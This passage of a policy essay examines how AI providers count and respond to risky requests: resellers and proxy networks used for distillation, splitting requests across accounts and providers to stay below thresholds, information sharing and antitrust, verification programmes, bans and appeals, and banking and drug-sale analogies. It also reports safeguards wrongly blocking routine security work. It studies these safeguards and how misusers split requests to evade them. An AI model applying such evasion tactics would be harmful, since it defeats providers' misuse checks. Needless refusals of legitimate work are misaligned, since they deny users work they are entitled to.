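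A reseller creates the opposite problem to a misuser with many accounts, because one operator sends requests for many users. Even if the provider links all 20,000 accounts correctly, the total combines all the reseller's customers, so the provider learns little about any one of them. The reseller could spread one customer's requests for help with a weapon over hundreds of accounts without the customer arranging it, and no account would contain the customer's full history. Safety identifiers would not help, because a reseller that breaks the provider's rules has no reason to supply accurate ones. The provider's main remedy is therefore to find and close the whole network.

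Some of the data may also come from people who had no part in any campaign. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a grey market in AI access that produces logs of users' exchanges as a by-product, and these logs can be used for distillation. A company that buys them gets Claude's answers without sending any requests that could be counted. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers the purchase of other people's conversations harder to stop than direct access.

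Many businesses use Claude through a large cloud company, which typically handles the customer's identity and payment details while the model's developer handles safety. An operator with accounts on both Anthropic's own API and a cloud platform may therefore look like two customers, and neither company may have enough information to link them. The proxy networks in the February disclosure spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and cloud platforms, and Moonshot's mixture of account types made its campaign harder to recognise as coordinated. To count a user's activity across platforms, the developer and the cloud company would need to exchange at least some identifiers.

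### Sharing between providers

Misusers can also split their use between competing providers, as the hacker accused of breaking into Mexican government bodies allegedly did. If four providers each set a threshold of five flagged requests a month, someone can send four to each and get 16 answers a month without crossing any threshold.

Providers have already helped each other identify such users. Anthropic identified who was behind some of the February campaigns partly because industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. In April, OpenAI confirmed it was exchanging information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit it founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2023. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying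 in China*, a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic and Google also take part, though both declined to comment.

The US government then offered its support. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, which accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One (2026) notes that it named no companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out its commitments. The administration would tell US companies what it knew about the actors and their tactics, help the companies coordinate with one another, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. None of this imposed any cost on the accused companies or obliged providers to share anything. (A separate House bill on model theft would create a voluntary channel for reporting attacks to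 the government.)

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until about October, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, including from distillation. These partnerships may involve sharing threat intelligence. In September, the NSA, FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a joint report naming six Chinese companies. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, sending their requests through multiple pathways. Martindale reports that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

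Companies could share some information without sharing whole conversations. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites a think tank's list of what they could share: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash lets two providers recognise the same prompt without exchanging its text, but even a small change in wording normally produces a different hash. Cryptographic methods may eventually allow more private matching of records. Shared indicators help providers find linked accounts, but they do not provide a combined count of flagged requests, which would also require classifiers that flag similar things.

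Sharing can spread mistakes too. If one provider wrongly labels a student as part of a proxy network and others act on that label, the student could lose access to every major model at once. Each provider should therefore examine its own evidence before acting on a shared indicator. Sharing also leaves gaps, because the Frontier Model Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, or any start-ups.

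### The antitrust question

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the providers' lawyers worry that sharing information about customers could violate it. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security adds that the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and that getting an official opinion on a specific plan often takes months.

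Both of Just Security's articles suggest that some exchange of technical information is probably already lawful. Antitrust officials have been more confident. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect large companies from competition.

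Cybersecurity offers a precedent for giving companies more certainty about antitrust law. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and the next year Congress wrote a protection for such sharing into law. An article in Just Security argues that AI needs both an agency statement and a statute, because a statement from federal agencies does not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. The article recommends a bill that its authors helped develop, but this point seems right.

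A U.S. Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would let companies exchange information in good faith about certain AI security risks, including distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and AI help with biological or offensive cyber weapons. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that security was its exclusive purpose and that, at most, an insubstantial part of the action served any other. That could be difficult for distillation, which U.S. officials estimate costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit. It should be easier for a suspected attempt to build a biological weapon, because providers have little commercial interest in the outcome.

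The bill also says its protection for sharing information does not permit boycotts. Two providers could tell each other about a suspicious account, but they might still take a legal risk if they agreed to both ban its owner. Deciding separately would be safer for the providers and better for anyone whom one of them has wrongly suspected.

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill. The debate was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether cooperation on AI safety fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies.

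## What happens after an account is flagged

A provider can respond to a flagged account with extra automated checks, a human review, questions to the user, reduced access, a suspension or a ban. Each of these is harder on an innocent user than the one before, so each should require stronger evidence. But if an account is sending several requests a second, the provider may have to suspend it before anyone has read them. Users who lose access can usually appeal.

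### Extra automated checks

When an account makes many risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may run a second automated check on everything the account sends to some GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. The user waits longer for each answer and gets none if the check fails. The checks are temporary, but new risky requests extend them. OpenAI sometimes lets the user retry a request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use this check.

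A count of flagged requests seems enough evidence for this step, since an innocent user mostly loses time. OpenAI also tells users that seeing the notice does not by itself mean they have broken its rules. The second check can correct a hasty judgement about the text, but it reveals little about the user and can't show whether their work is authorised.

According to an earlier version of its guide to abuse monitoring on Azure, Microsoft may also use AI models to review a sample of the flagged material first. Employees may then look at it if the automated result is too uncertain or automated review is unavailable.

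### Human review

OpenAI gives accounts strikes for risky use and escalates some accounts to experts, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report. OpenAI needs reviewers because its automated monitor makes many mistakes. In a test on deliberately difficult cases, only 37% of the user prompts and 24% of the model responses that the monitor flagged were high-risk or harmful.

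Ordinary traffic contains easier cases than this test, which should reduce the share of flags that are false alarms. But it also contains far fewer harmful requests, which should raise that share. OpenAI acknowledges that false positives create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem and can delay the detection of real attackers.

OpenAI considers how much real-world harm an account's use could cause and what the user seems to intend. It may act against work that has both defensive and offensive uses if it sees signs of malice or a pattern of escalation. A reviewer who reads a whole session might notice that a user who claimed to own a server later asked which company it belonged to. Reading someone's conversations is an intrusion even if no action follows, so a person should normally review an account only after it has exceeded the threshold and failed a second automated check.

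Microsoft lets certain customers with confidential data opt out of human review, but warns that detection may then be less accurate. It still notifies these customers of suspected abuse, and advises them to be ready to respond so they can avoid a service interruption.

### Questions for the user

After its review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. It typically gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases, and may suspend or end access if the problem continues. This works well for a business whose users caused the problem, because the business can find and stop them. Anthropic also warns users. For API customers, it ties warnings to "ongoing thresholds" of violations across the customer's entire account.

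The provider learns nothing new from a warning unless the user replies. In an inquiry, the provider can ask for proof of several things, some of which are much easier to prove than others.

Identity is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic may ask for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which an outside company, Persona, checks. OpenAI makes no exceptions when it asks for identification, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* This is presumably a problem for anyone without valid ID.

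Proof of identity does not show where someone works. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that employee badges and student cards are not acceptable documents. A company email address is some evidence of employment, and a business registration number shows that the company exists. But an employee of a real security firm may still be attacking a system that nobody has hired the firm to test.

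A contract that names the systems and dates can show that a test is authorised. The provider can compare the named systems with those in the account's requests and confirm the contract with the systems' owner, using contact details it found independently. It should allow for confidentiality agreements, perhaps by accepting a redacted contract with confirmation from the client.

None of this establishes intent. A penetration tester with a valid contract could sell what they find, and a hobbyist without an employer or a contract may be harmless. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) makes wider access depend on greater confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. These are probably the right questions, because the provider can check the answers.

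A user's failure to answer an inquiry convincingly is not always enough to justify a ban. The cruder threshold in the earlier example flagged 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. If 95% of the attackers cannot give a convincing answer, and 5% of the innocent users also fail to give one, perhaps because they missed the email, about 86 attackers and 500 innocent users fail the inquiry. If the provider banned them all, about 85% of the people banned would be innocent. The finer threshold flagged only about 100 innocent users, so about five of them would fail, along with the 86 attackers. A failed inquiry can therefore support a ban when the original flag was strong evidence of misuse. When the flag was weak evidence, the provider should limit the account's risky uses until the user answers.

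### Reduced access

OpenAI tried such a limit with GPT-5.3-Codex by sending traffic that its monitors considered risky to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. Affected users could regain the stronger model by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, the company's verification programme for security work. Users could see which model had answered in the API's request logs, but at first only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool notified them of the switch. They could report mistakes through a feedback command.

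OpenAI intended to replace its account-level checks with request-level ones "in most cases". It seems not to have finished, because the extra checks for GPT-5.6 can apply to every request an account makes.

Request-level checks are less disruptive for a programmer who spends one afternoon on security work, because the rest of their work continues as usual. But they would discard the evidence that comes from volume, unless the provider kept counting in the background and acted only on extreme totals. A sensible compromise is to restrict only the capability that caused the concern. A high count confirmed by a second automated check seems enough to justify this, provided the user knows about the restriction and can get it lifted.

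### Verification before access

Professionals can also verify their identity before they are flagged. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it based identity checks partly on volume. Logged-in users could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced hacking abilities by default, but frequent users had to verify their identity to keep access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm had created friction for good-faith work.

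By May, verification mattered more at the start. OpenAI gave the example of a request for a working demonstration of an attack on a published vulnerability. Without Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 would refuse or OpenAI's safeguards would flag the chat, but the model wrote the code for users who had that access. Even for them, it offered only defensive help when asked to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists who had passed stronger checks, complied with that request.

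The programme now has two levels. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals in defensive work. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and individuals cannot apply for it. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. It also considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, so meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. Independent researchers with Blue access still get the standard safeguards on Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, because only Red reduces refusals there.

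Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three tiers (*Cyber Verification Program*, current version, 2026).

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
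| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently slower because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access verify their identity and describe their work. An organisation goes through a business check and states that it has certain security controls. Red Team Access requires evidence of experience. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report, statement of work or client reference. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with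 the US government.

A company with its own testing team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic does not appear to examine the permission for every test, so a flagged account could still require an inquiry into a particular job, even if its owner is in the programme.

By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A penetration testing firm works mostly for clients, so it needs a second approval, which has a target of about a week. If both reviews met their targets, the firm would wait about three weeks, which is longer than many tests last.

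Anthropic may also refuse applicants who have done nothing wrong. An earlier October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons that include being unable to confirm what an organisation does, the legal environment where it operates, and the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of misuse and should not count against an account in a later inquiry. Refused applicants keep ordinary access and can reapply after seven days.

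AppSec Santa (2026) describes an approved applicant's experience of the programme. Claude had blocked the author's analysis of a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, but allowed the same work after approval. The example illustrates how context about an organisation can resolve a case that a classifier cannot, but one successful application is little evidence of how often the programme works.

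Approved users still run into blocks. In an email that Fintable (2026) published, Anthropic gives an approved organisation a form for reporting suspected false positives and promises its team will review the specific block. Some requests, such as help developing ransomware, remain prohibited for everyone.

### Checking everyone or only the flagged

When a few answers could cause serious harm, verifying users before giving them access protects better than an inquiry after a flag, because unverified people never get those answers. It also lets honest users collect their documents before a job starts, whereas an inquiry may interrupt the job.

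An inquiry after a flag gives the provider more evidence than advance verification does, because it can compare the user's explanation with a record of what the account has done. A contract for testing one hospital, for example, won't explain scans of thirty banks. Advance verification relies on documents that an attacker can take time to prepare, and a successful applicant gets more powerful tools. OpenAI acknowledges that its vetting won't stop every malicious applicant, that its identity-checking contractor could make mistakes and that banned users could return under new identities. Both companies therefore keep monitoring approved users and can withdraw their access.

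Whether it bothers fewer people to verify users in advance or to inquire after a flag depends on how many of them would eventually cross the threshold. In the invented example of 100,000 security professionals, a threshold of five flagged requests a month led to about 56,000 inquiries every month. Verifying all 100,000 once would take less work than two months of those inquiries. Advance checks would be mostly wasted on the other users in that example, because only about 23 of them crossed the threshold each month.

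A provider can combine the approaches by recording what an inquiry has established. If a tester has shown a valid contract, the provider should not ask the same questions about further requests involving the same systems while the contract lasts. The exemption shouldn't cover other targets, because one valid contract would then let the tester target any system.

### Suspension and bans

When OpenAI suspends a user or an organisation for exceeding its cyber thresholds, further requests return an error labelled "cyber_policy". The suspension apparently lasts seven days, since OpenAI tells customers who need access back before "the 7-day period ends" to contact support.

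A short suspension can be justified on less evidence than a ban, particularly when it gives reviewers time to look at a fast attack. A one-day suspension of every account over the finer threshold would stop 90 attackers and lock out about 100 innocent users. With the cruder threshold, it would stop the same 90 attackers but lock out 10,000 innocent users. A provider should therefore reserve automatic suspension for counts or speeds that honest users hardly ever reach, and review each case within hours.

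Before a permanent ban, a reviewer should also have found specific harmful conduct or a false answer, such as a forged contract. The user should normally have had a chance to respond, though an exception is reasonable where a warning would help an attacker complete the attack. The same evidence may lead to a referral to the police, which raises separate legal questions.

When OpenAI suspects a user of violating its rules on dangerous biology, it may first hold back the user's answers while it runs extra checks. If it has high confidence in a violation, it blocks the user's safety identifier from all its models, and it says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. An app could presumably restore a wrongly blocked customer by issuing a new identifier, but OpenAI asks apps to stop blocked users from returning through new accounts. A block that cannot be reversed requires extremely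 strong evidence, because even high confidence will sometimes be misplaced.

A ban can also affect people who had no part in the suspicious activity. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a customer complains that the company banned a whole organisation without explaining which conversations were the problem. According to the complaint, the organisation's separate API account kept working and was billed, but administrators could not see usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. Anthropic's side of the case is not public. If the complaint is accurate, the ban made it harder for the organisation to investigate its own staff.

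### Mistakes and appeals

Anthropic reports that it banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans (Anthropic, 2025). For the first half of 2025, it reports 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2025). For the second half of 2025, it reports 1.45 million bans (Anthropic, 2026), and the campaign group No AI Lockout quotes the company's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals.

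The numbers then rose sharply. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026. About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from about 3% six months earlier. The higher rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that its reviewers became more willing to correct them, or that different kinds of users appealed.

The 42,000 reversals equal about 0.4% of the bans in that period, but the error rate could be higher because some wrongly banned users may not appeal and reviewers may miss some mistakes. As a hypothetical example, if one wrongly banned user in five appealed and reviewers recognised half of those mistakes, 420,000 bans would have been wrong, or nearly 4%. The totals also cover every kind of ban, including those for using Claude from an unsupported country. They do not show how many accounts Anthropic flagged for high volumes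 of dangerous requests, or how many of those it later cleared. OpenAI and Microsoft do not appear to publish comparable totals for bans and appeals.

Vaughan (2026) lists reports from users of OpenAI's Codex who say its safeguards blocked or flagged routine server administration, internal documentation and authorised defensive work. Vaughan concludes that people in security-related jobs are disproportionately affected. That is plausible, but the list leaves out professionals who worked without trouble, so it can't be used to estimate how often legitimate work is blocked or flagged.

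None of the three companies appears to publish how long appeals take. Anthropic warns on its appeals page that replies are slower than usual because of a recent launch and more email. For a freelancer mid-contract, a successful appeal may come too late to save the job. Banned users can log in to appeal. Those who had a personal plan can also export their data, although the violation may limit what they can take. People whose organisation is on hold can ask for a review with a single click.

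OpenAI has acknowledged wrongly suspending a group of users at least once. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status record, shows that the company restored their access on 5 June. The incident lasted less than three hours.

A user called Madbaron claims in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* that an immediate appeal was automatically rejected, while people who waited got their accounts back. A support representative replied that OpenAI had banned Madbaron's account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. Outsiders cannot tell which version is correct. The representative also confirmed that support cannot reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review, so a user whose appeal failed because of a fault that OpenAI discovered only later might be unable to recover the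 account.

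## What volume thresholds did in banking and medicines

American banks and drug wholesalers were reporting unusual volumes to the government decades before AI providers began counting requests, and pharmacies nationwide have limited sales of one cold medicine since 2006. All three systems rely on counting, so their history gives some idea of what counting can detect and how people behave once they know they are being monitored.

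### Two kinds of bank report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US financial institutions send two main kinds of report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. A bank must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if the customer owns a busy restaurant and does so every week. A suspicious activity report depends on the judgement of bank staff, who have to notice something odd and explain why it looks odd.

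In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, institutions filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, calculates that the inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Adjusting it would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Inflation made the rule much stricter without anyone deciding that it should be, and a fixed threshold for AI requests could also become stricter as ordinary use grows.

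Suspicious activity reports also have minimum amounts, generally $5,000 for banks, but these have less effect on the number of reports. Doubling the minimums for both kinds of report would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%, according to a FinCEN analysis that GAO cites.

Investigators open very few of the cash reports. Of the 167 million that institutions filed between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's portal. In 2023, they opened less than 3% of them, even when GAO included most agencies' internal systems. These figures only roughly measure use, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, or read the main details in search results without opening a report.

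Yet 96% of the agencies in GAO's survey used cash reports, and 91% considered them important. This makes sense if investigators mostly use the reports as a database, searching for the names of people they already suspect. They need only a few reports but can't know in advance which ones. That is a reason to keep the records, but not evidence that a cash transaction over $10,000 is a good sign of crime. About 90% of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said this would have been about as efficient.

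Banks may skip cash reports for some businesses that routinely handle cash, much as an AI provider might set a higher threshold for a verified security firm. But large and regional banks told GAO that they use few exemptions, because an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries more legal risk than filing the report. Food and drink shops alone therefore appeared in 8.7 million cash reports over ten years, and agencies opened only 1.8% of these in 2023. If a law made it safer for AI providers to report a customer than to clear one, honest penetration testers could be reported routinely too.

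### Splitting deposits

Someone with $27,000 in cash can avoid a cash report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is called structuring, and it has been a federal crime since 1986, even when the money is legal.

Structuring, or splitting transactions to stay below a reporting threshold, creates a great deal of work. FinCEN (2024) counted about 1.3 million suspicious activity reports citing structuring in fiscal year 2023, more than a quarter of that year's total. The threshold for currency transaction reports therefore also leads financial institutions to file many suspicious activity reports.

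Officials from most of the agencies that GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the $10,000 threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it, and many said that this makes them easier to catch in other ways. Agencies opened reports of structuring more than 450,000 times a year between 2019 and 2022. Counting only the cash reports that investigators open leaves out this benefit.

But innocent people also split deposits. Bank representatives told GAO that some customers cancel or split large transactions because they don't want to give personal information. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of cases in which the IRS had seized money over suspected structuring. In about nine out of ten, the money appeared to come from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it treats staying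 just below a threshold as proof of guilt, particularly with users who value their privacy.

Since 1987 banks have also had to add up a person's cash transactions over a day, including those at different branches. This is the banking version of linking accounts, and it has similar problems. Some banks collect names for transactions as small as $500 in case the total later passes $10,000. One large bank described reports that named more than 750 parties, and some investigators said very large reports can combine unrelated people and hide the money trail.

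Lowering a reporting threshold can be far more disruptive than raising it. Since 2025 FinCEN has required money services businesses in parts of the south-western border region, such as cheque cashers, to report much smaller cash transactions. The first version of the order started at $200. The current one starts at $1,000 and runs until March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). One small business estimated that the $200 threshold would take it from nine reports a week to 50,000 (Cato Institute, 2026). The figure comes from court papers challenging the order and covers only one firm, but it shows how quickly the workload can grow once a threshold is low enough to include ordinary customers' transactions.

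Elsewhere, lawmakers and officials are proposing or considering higher thresholds. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would triple the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reports that FinCEN's director said in July that senior officials might raise the thresholds. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer. Taking that into account would be a step from a single threshold for everyone towards something like the peer groups described earlier.

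The IRS's criminal investigators want to keep the reporting threshold at $10,000. In 46% of the investigations they opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had at least one cash report below $20,000, according to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). This is weaker evidence for the threshold than it seems, because about 65% of cash reports are below $20,000. Anyone with several reports will probably have a small one, and investigators might have found that person's larger reports anyway. GAO found that in a year, agencies open 3.4% of reports above $50,000 and 2.2% of smaller ones, which suggests the larger ones are somewhat more useful.

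### Cato's argument from the banking record

The Cato Institute also uses this history to argue against KYC laws for AI. It says that in a single year the Bank Secrecy Act cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports, but led to only 275 investigations by the IRS. In 1994 Congress ordered the Treasury to cut cash reports by at least 30%, in 2001 it complained about their volume again, and in 2020 it asked for a review of the threshold. Cato considers all of these efforts failures. It expects KYC laws for AI to work even less well, because vague categories would produce even more reports, each less useful than a bank's, for agencies that have not shown they can sift through them.

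The figure of 275 comes from *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an analysis by Cato's Nicholas Anthony (2026), and it is somewhat too low. He had no total for IRS investigations in 2025, so he assumed 2,631 based on earlier years. The actual number was 2,792, according to The Washington Times (2025). The IRS says that 11.7% of its investigations began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, which makes about 327. Of these, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report. Anthony appears to have misread these percentages, since he gives 11.7% as the share of all investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. Counting only the cases that began with such a report, and using his lower total, gives 275.

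The total of 28.7 million reports also needs correcting, because it includes 1.8 million reports of foreign bank accounts, which people generally file about themselves.

Even 327 is tiny next to 28.7 million, but that comparison can't tell us much about how good the reporting system is. The IRS opened fewer than 2,800 criminal investigations of any kind that year, so even if every one had begun with a report, there would have been only about one investigation for every 10,000 reports. Anthony's count also covers only one of the roughly 464 agencies that can search the reports.

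FinCEN reports much larger numbers. In fiscal year 2025, the FBI arrested 5,957 people tied to Bank Secrecy Act reports, and courts convicted 2,795. About 48% of the FBI's active investigations in its organised crime and drug programme were linked to suspicious activity or cash transaction reports, as were 39% in complex financial crime and 15% in international terrorism. At the IRS, 88.6% of new investigations had a Bank Secrecy Act filing on the main subject. The IRS (2026) reports that its cases using such filings had a 98% conviction rate over three years and led to more than $450 million in forfeited assets.

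These figures probably exaggerate the reports' value as much as Cato's figure understates it. Someone who launders a lot of cash will have cash reports filed on him whether or not they help to catch him, and a 98% conviction rate means little without the rate for similar cases that had no reports. Anthony's best argument is that most of the information seems to help after investigators have already noticed a crime, when they could ask a judge for a warrant for the bank's records. GAO's finding that most agencies could have used other sources gives this some support, although many of those agencies would have worked less efficiently, and the usual substitutes included other reports under the same law.

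Nobody seems to have measured how many cases would have failed, or never started, without the reports. GAO estimated that only 13% of agencies track their use of cash reports, and few of those track results. FinCEN's own survey is very favourable, but the agency warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

The $59 billion is also hard to interpret. Anthony took it from a 2023 LexisNexis study of what institutions spend on complying with financial crime rules, so it covers much more than writing reports. At 11 banks that GAO studied, reporting suspicious and other activity made up 28% of compliance costs on average, and verifying customers' identities made up 29%. The banks' total compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million, according to GAO, quoted in regreport.info's *Report outlines key tools law enforcement using to follow, prosecute money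 laundering* (2020).

Cash reports probably account for a small part of the $59 billion bill. FinCEN's estimates imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, while some banks and credit unions told GAO that the true cost was between $10 and $81. Across 21.5 million reports a year, these figures give a total of between about $73 million and $1.7 billion, so removing every cash report would save at most about 3% of the bill.

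The IRS figures also allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of report.

| Report | Filed in fiscal year 2025 | IRS investigations that began with one | Reports per investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity | 4.8 million | About 290 | About 16,000 |
| Cash | 21.5 million | About 30 | About 715,000 |

(The last two columns are calculations from the IRS's percentages and its total of 2,792 investigations. Some investigations will have begun with reports from earlier years.)

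A suspicious activity report was over 40 times as likely as a cash report to start an IRS investigation. Cato's evidence is therefore strongest against a rule that would make AI providers report everyone who passes a fixed number of requests. A volume threshold that leads to an inquiry is closer to the suspicious activity report, since somebody considers the circumstances before anyone tells the government. Cato's concern about the cost of KYC checks still applies, however, because identity checks cost these banks about as much as all their reporting. A law that required such checks for every AI customer would be expensive even if providers never filed a report.

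### Opioid orders

The duty of wholesalers that sell controlled drugs to pharmacies is closer to what AI providers do. A 1971 regulation requires each wholesaler to run a system for detecting suspicious orders and to report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. The regulation sets no numerical threshold, so companies set their own, usually a monthly quantity of each drug for each pharmacy.

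These thresholds often failed because the companies did not act on them. A 2018 House Energy and Commerce Committee report on opioid sales in West Virginia found that McKesson, one of the largest wholesalers, had an internal threshold of 8,000 pills a month. In 2007 it shipped an average of about 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, about 36 times the threshold, to a single pharmacy in Kermit, a town of about 400 people.

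McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle federal claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders, and it introduced a new monitoring programme. In 2017 it paid $150 million over similar claims. According to the Justice Department, the company handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious, all involving one customer it had recently dropped.

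Wholesalers commonly based a pharmacy's threshold on its past purchases and let it ask for an increase. A pharmacy that had always bought far too much would therefore start with a high threshold, and wholesalers had an incentive to grant increases because each one meant more sales. AI providers have the same incentive, because the accounts that send the most requests often pay the most.

Masters Pharmaceutical, a smaller wholesaler, had software that worked reasonably well at holding unusual orders for review. But its staff often released these orders without a proper explanation from the pharmacy, or reduced or deleted them so that they no longer stood out, and did not report them. The DEA revoked the company's registration, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2017. The court accepted that a company did not have to report an order if investigating it cleared up the suspicion,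 but otherwise it did.

The wholesalers argued that they filled orders from licensed pharmacies, which filled prescriptions from licensed doctors. A federal judge accepted much of this in 2022, when he rejected claims by the city of Huntington and the surrounding county in West Virginia. He found that doctors' good-faith prescribing had determined the volume of opioids there. An appeals court overturned his ruling in 2025 and sent the case back. The wholesalers had a point about evidence, since a high volume of pills doesn't show whether the patients needed them. But the regulation required companies to investigate and report unusual orders, which they could do without knowing each patient.

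Each wholesaler could also see only its own sales, so a pharmacy could buy from several of them and stay below every threshold. The DEA collected sales data from all the companies but did not begin sharing limited information with them until 2018. After thousands of lawsuits over the opioid epidemic, McKesson and the two other largest wholesalers agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle claims by states and local governments. The settlement also required them to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their data.

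### Limits on a cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose, but small illegal laboratories also use it to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has limited each customer's purchases from shops to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Shops keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check photo identification and record sales in a logbook.

Nine grams is about 366 ordinary 30-milligram tablets. Someone who takes the maximum labelled dose of eight tablets a day needs 240 in 30 days, so the limit is about 50% above that. Few legitimate customers reach it, and the pharmacist doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions.

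With paper logs, a buyer could still get around the limit by visiting several shops. Many states therefore adopted an electronic log, the National Precursor Log Exchange, which adds up a person's purchases across participating shops and states in real time and alerts the cashier to stop any sale that would exceed the limit. No US bank or AI provider has anything quite like it.

Methamphetamine makers still got around the limits by recruiting groups of buyers who each stayed within them, and some buyers used false identification. Police called this smurfing, a word they also use for structuring with several depositors. GAO reported in 2013 that the number of methamphetamine laboratories police found fell sharply after the sales restrictions but rose again after 2007, partly because of smurfing and partly because a new method needed less pseudoephedrine. It concluded that electronic tracking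 helped to enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of laboratories. In Oregon, which had required a prescription since 2006, the number had fallen by more than 90% from its peak, although some neighbouring states without that rule also had large declines.

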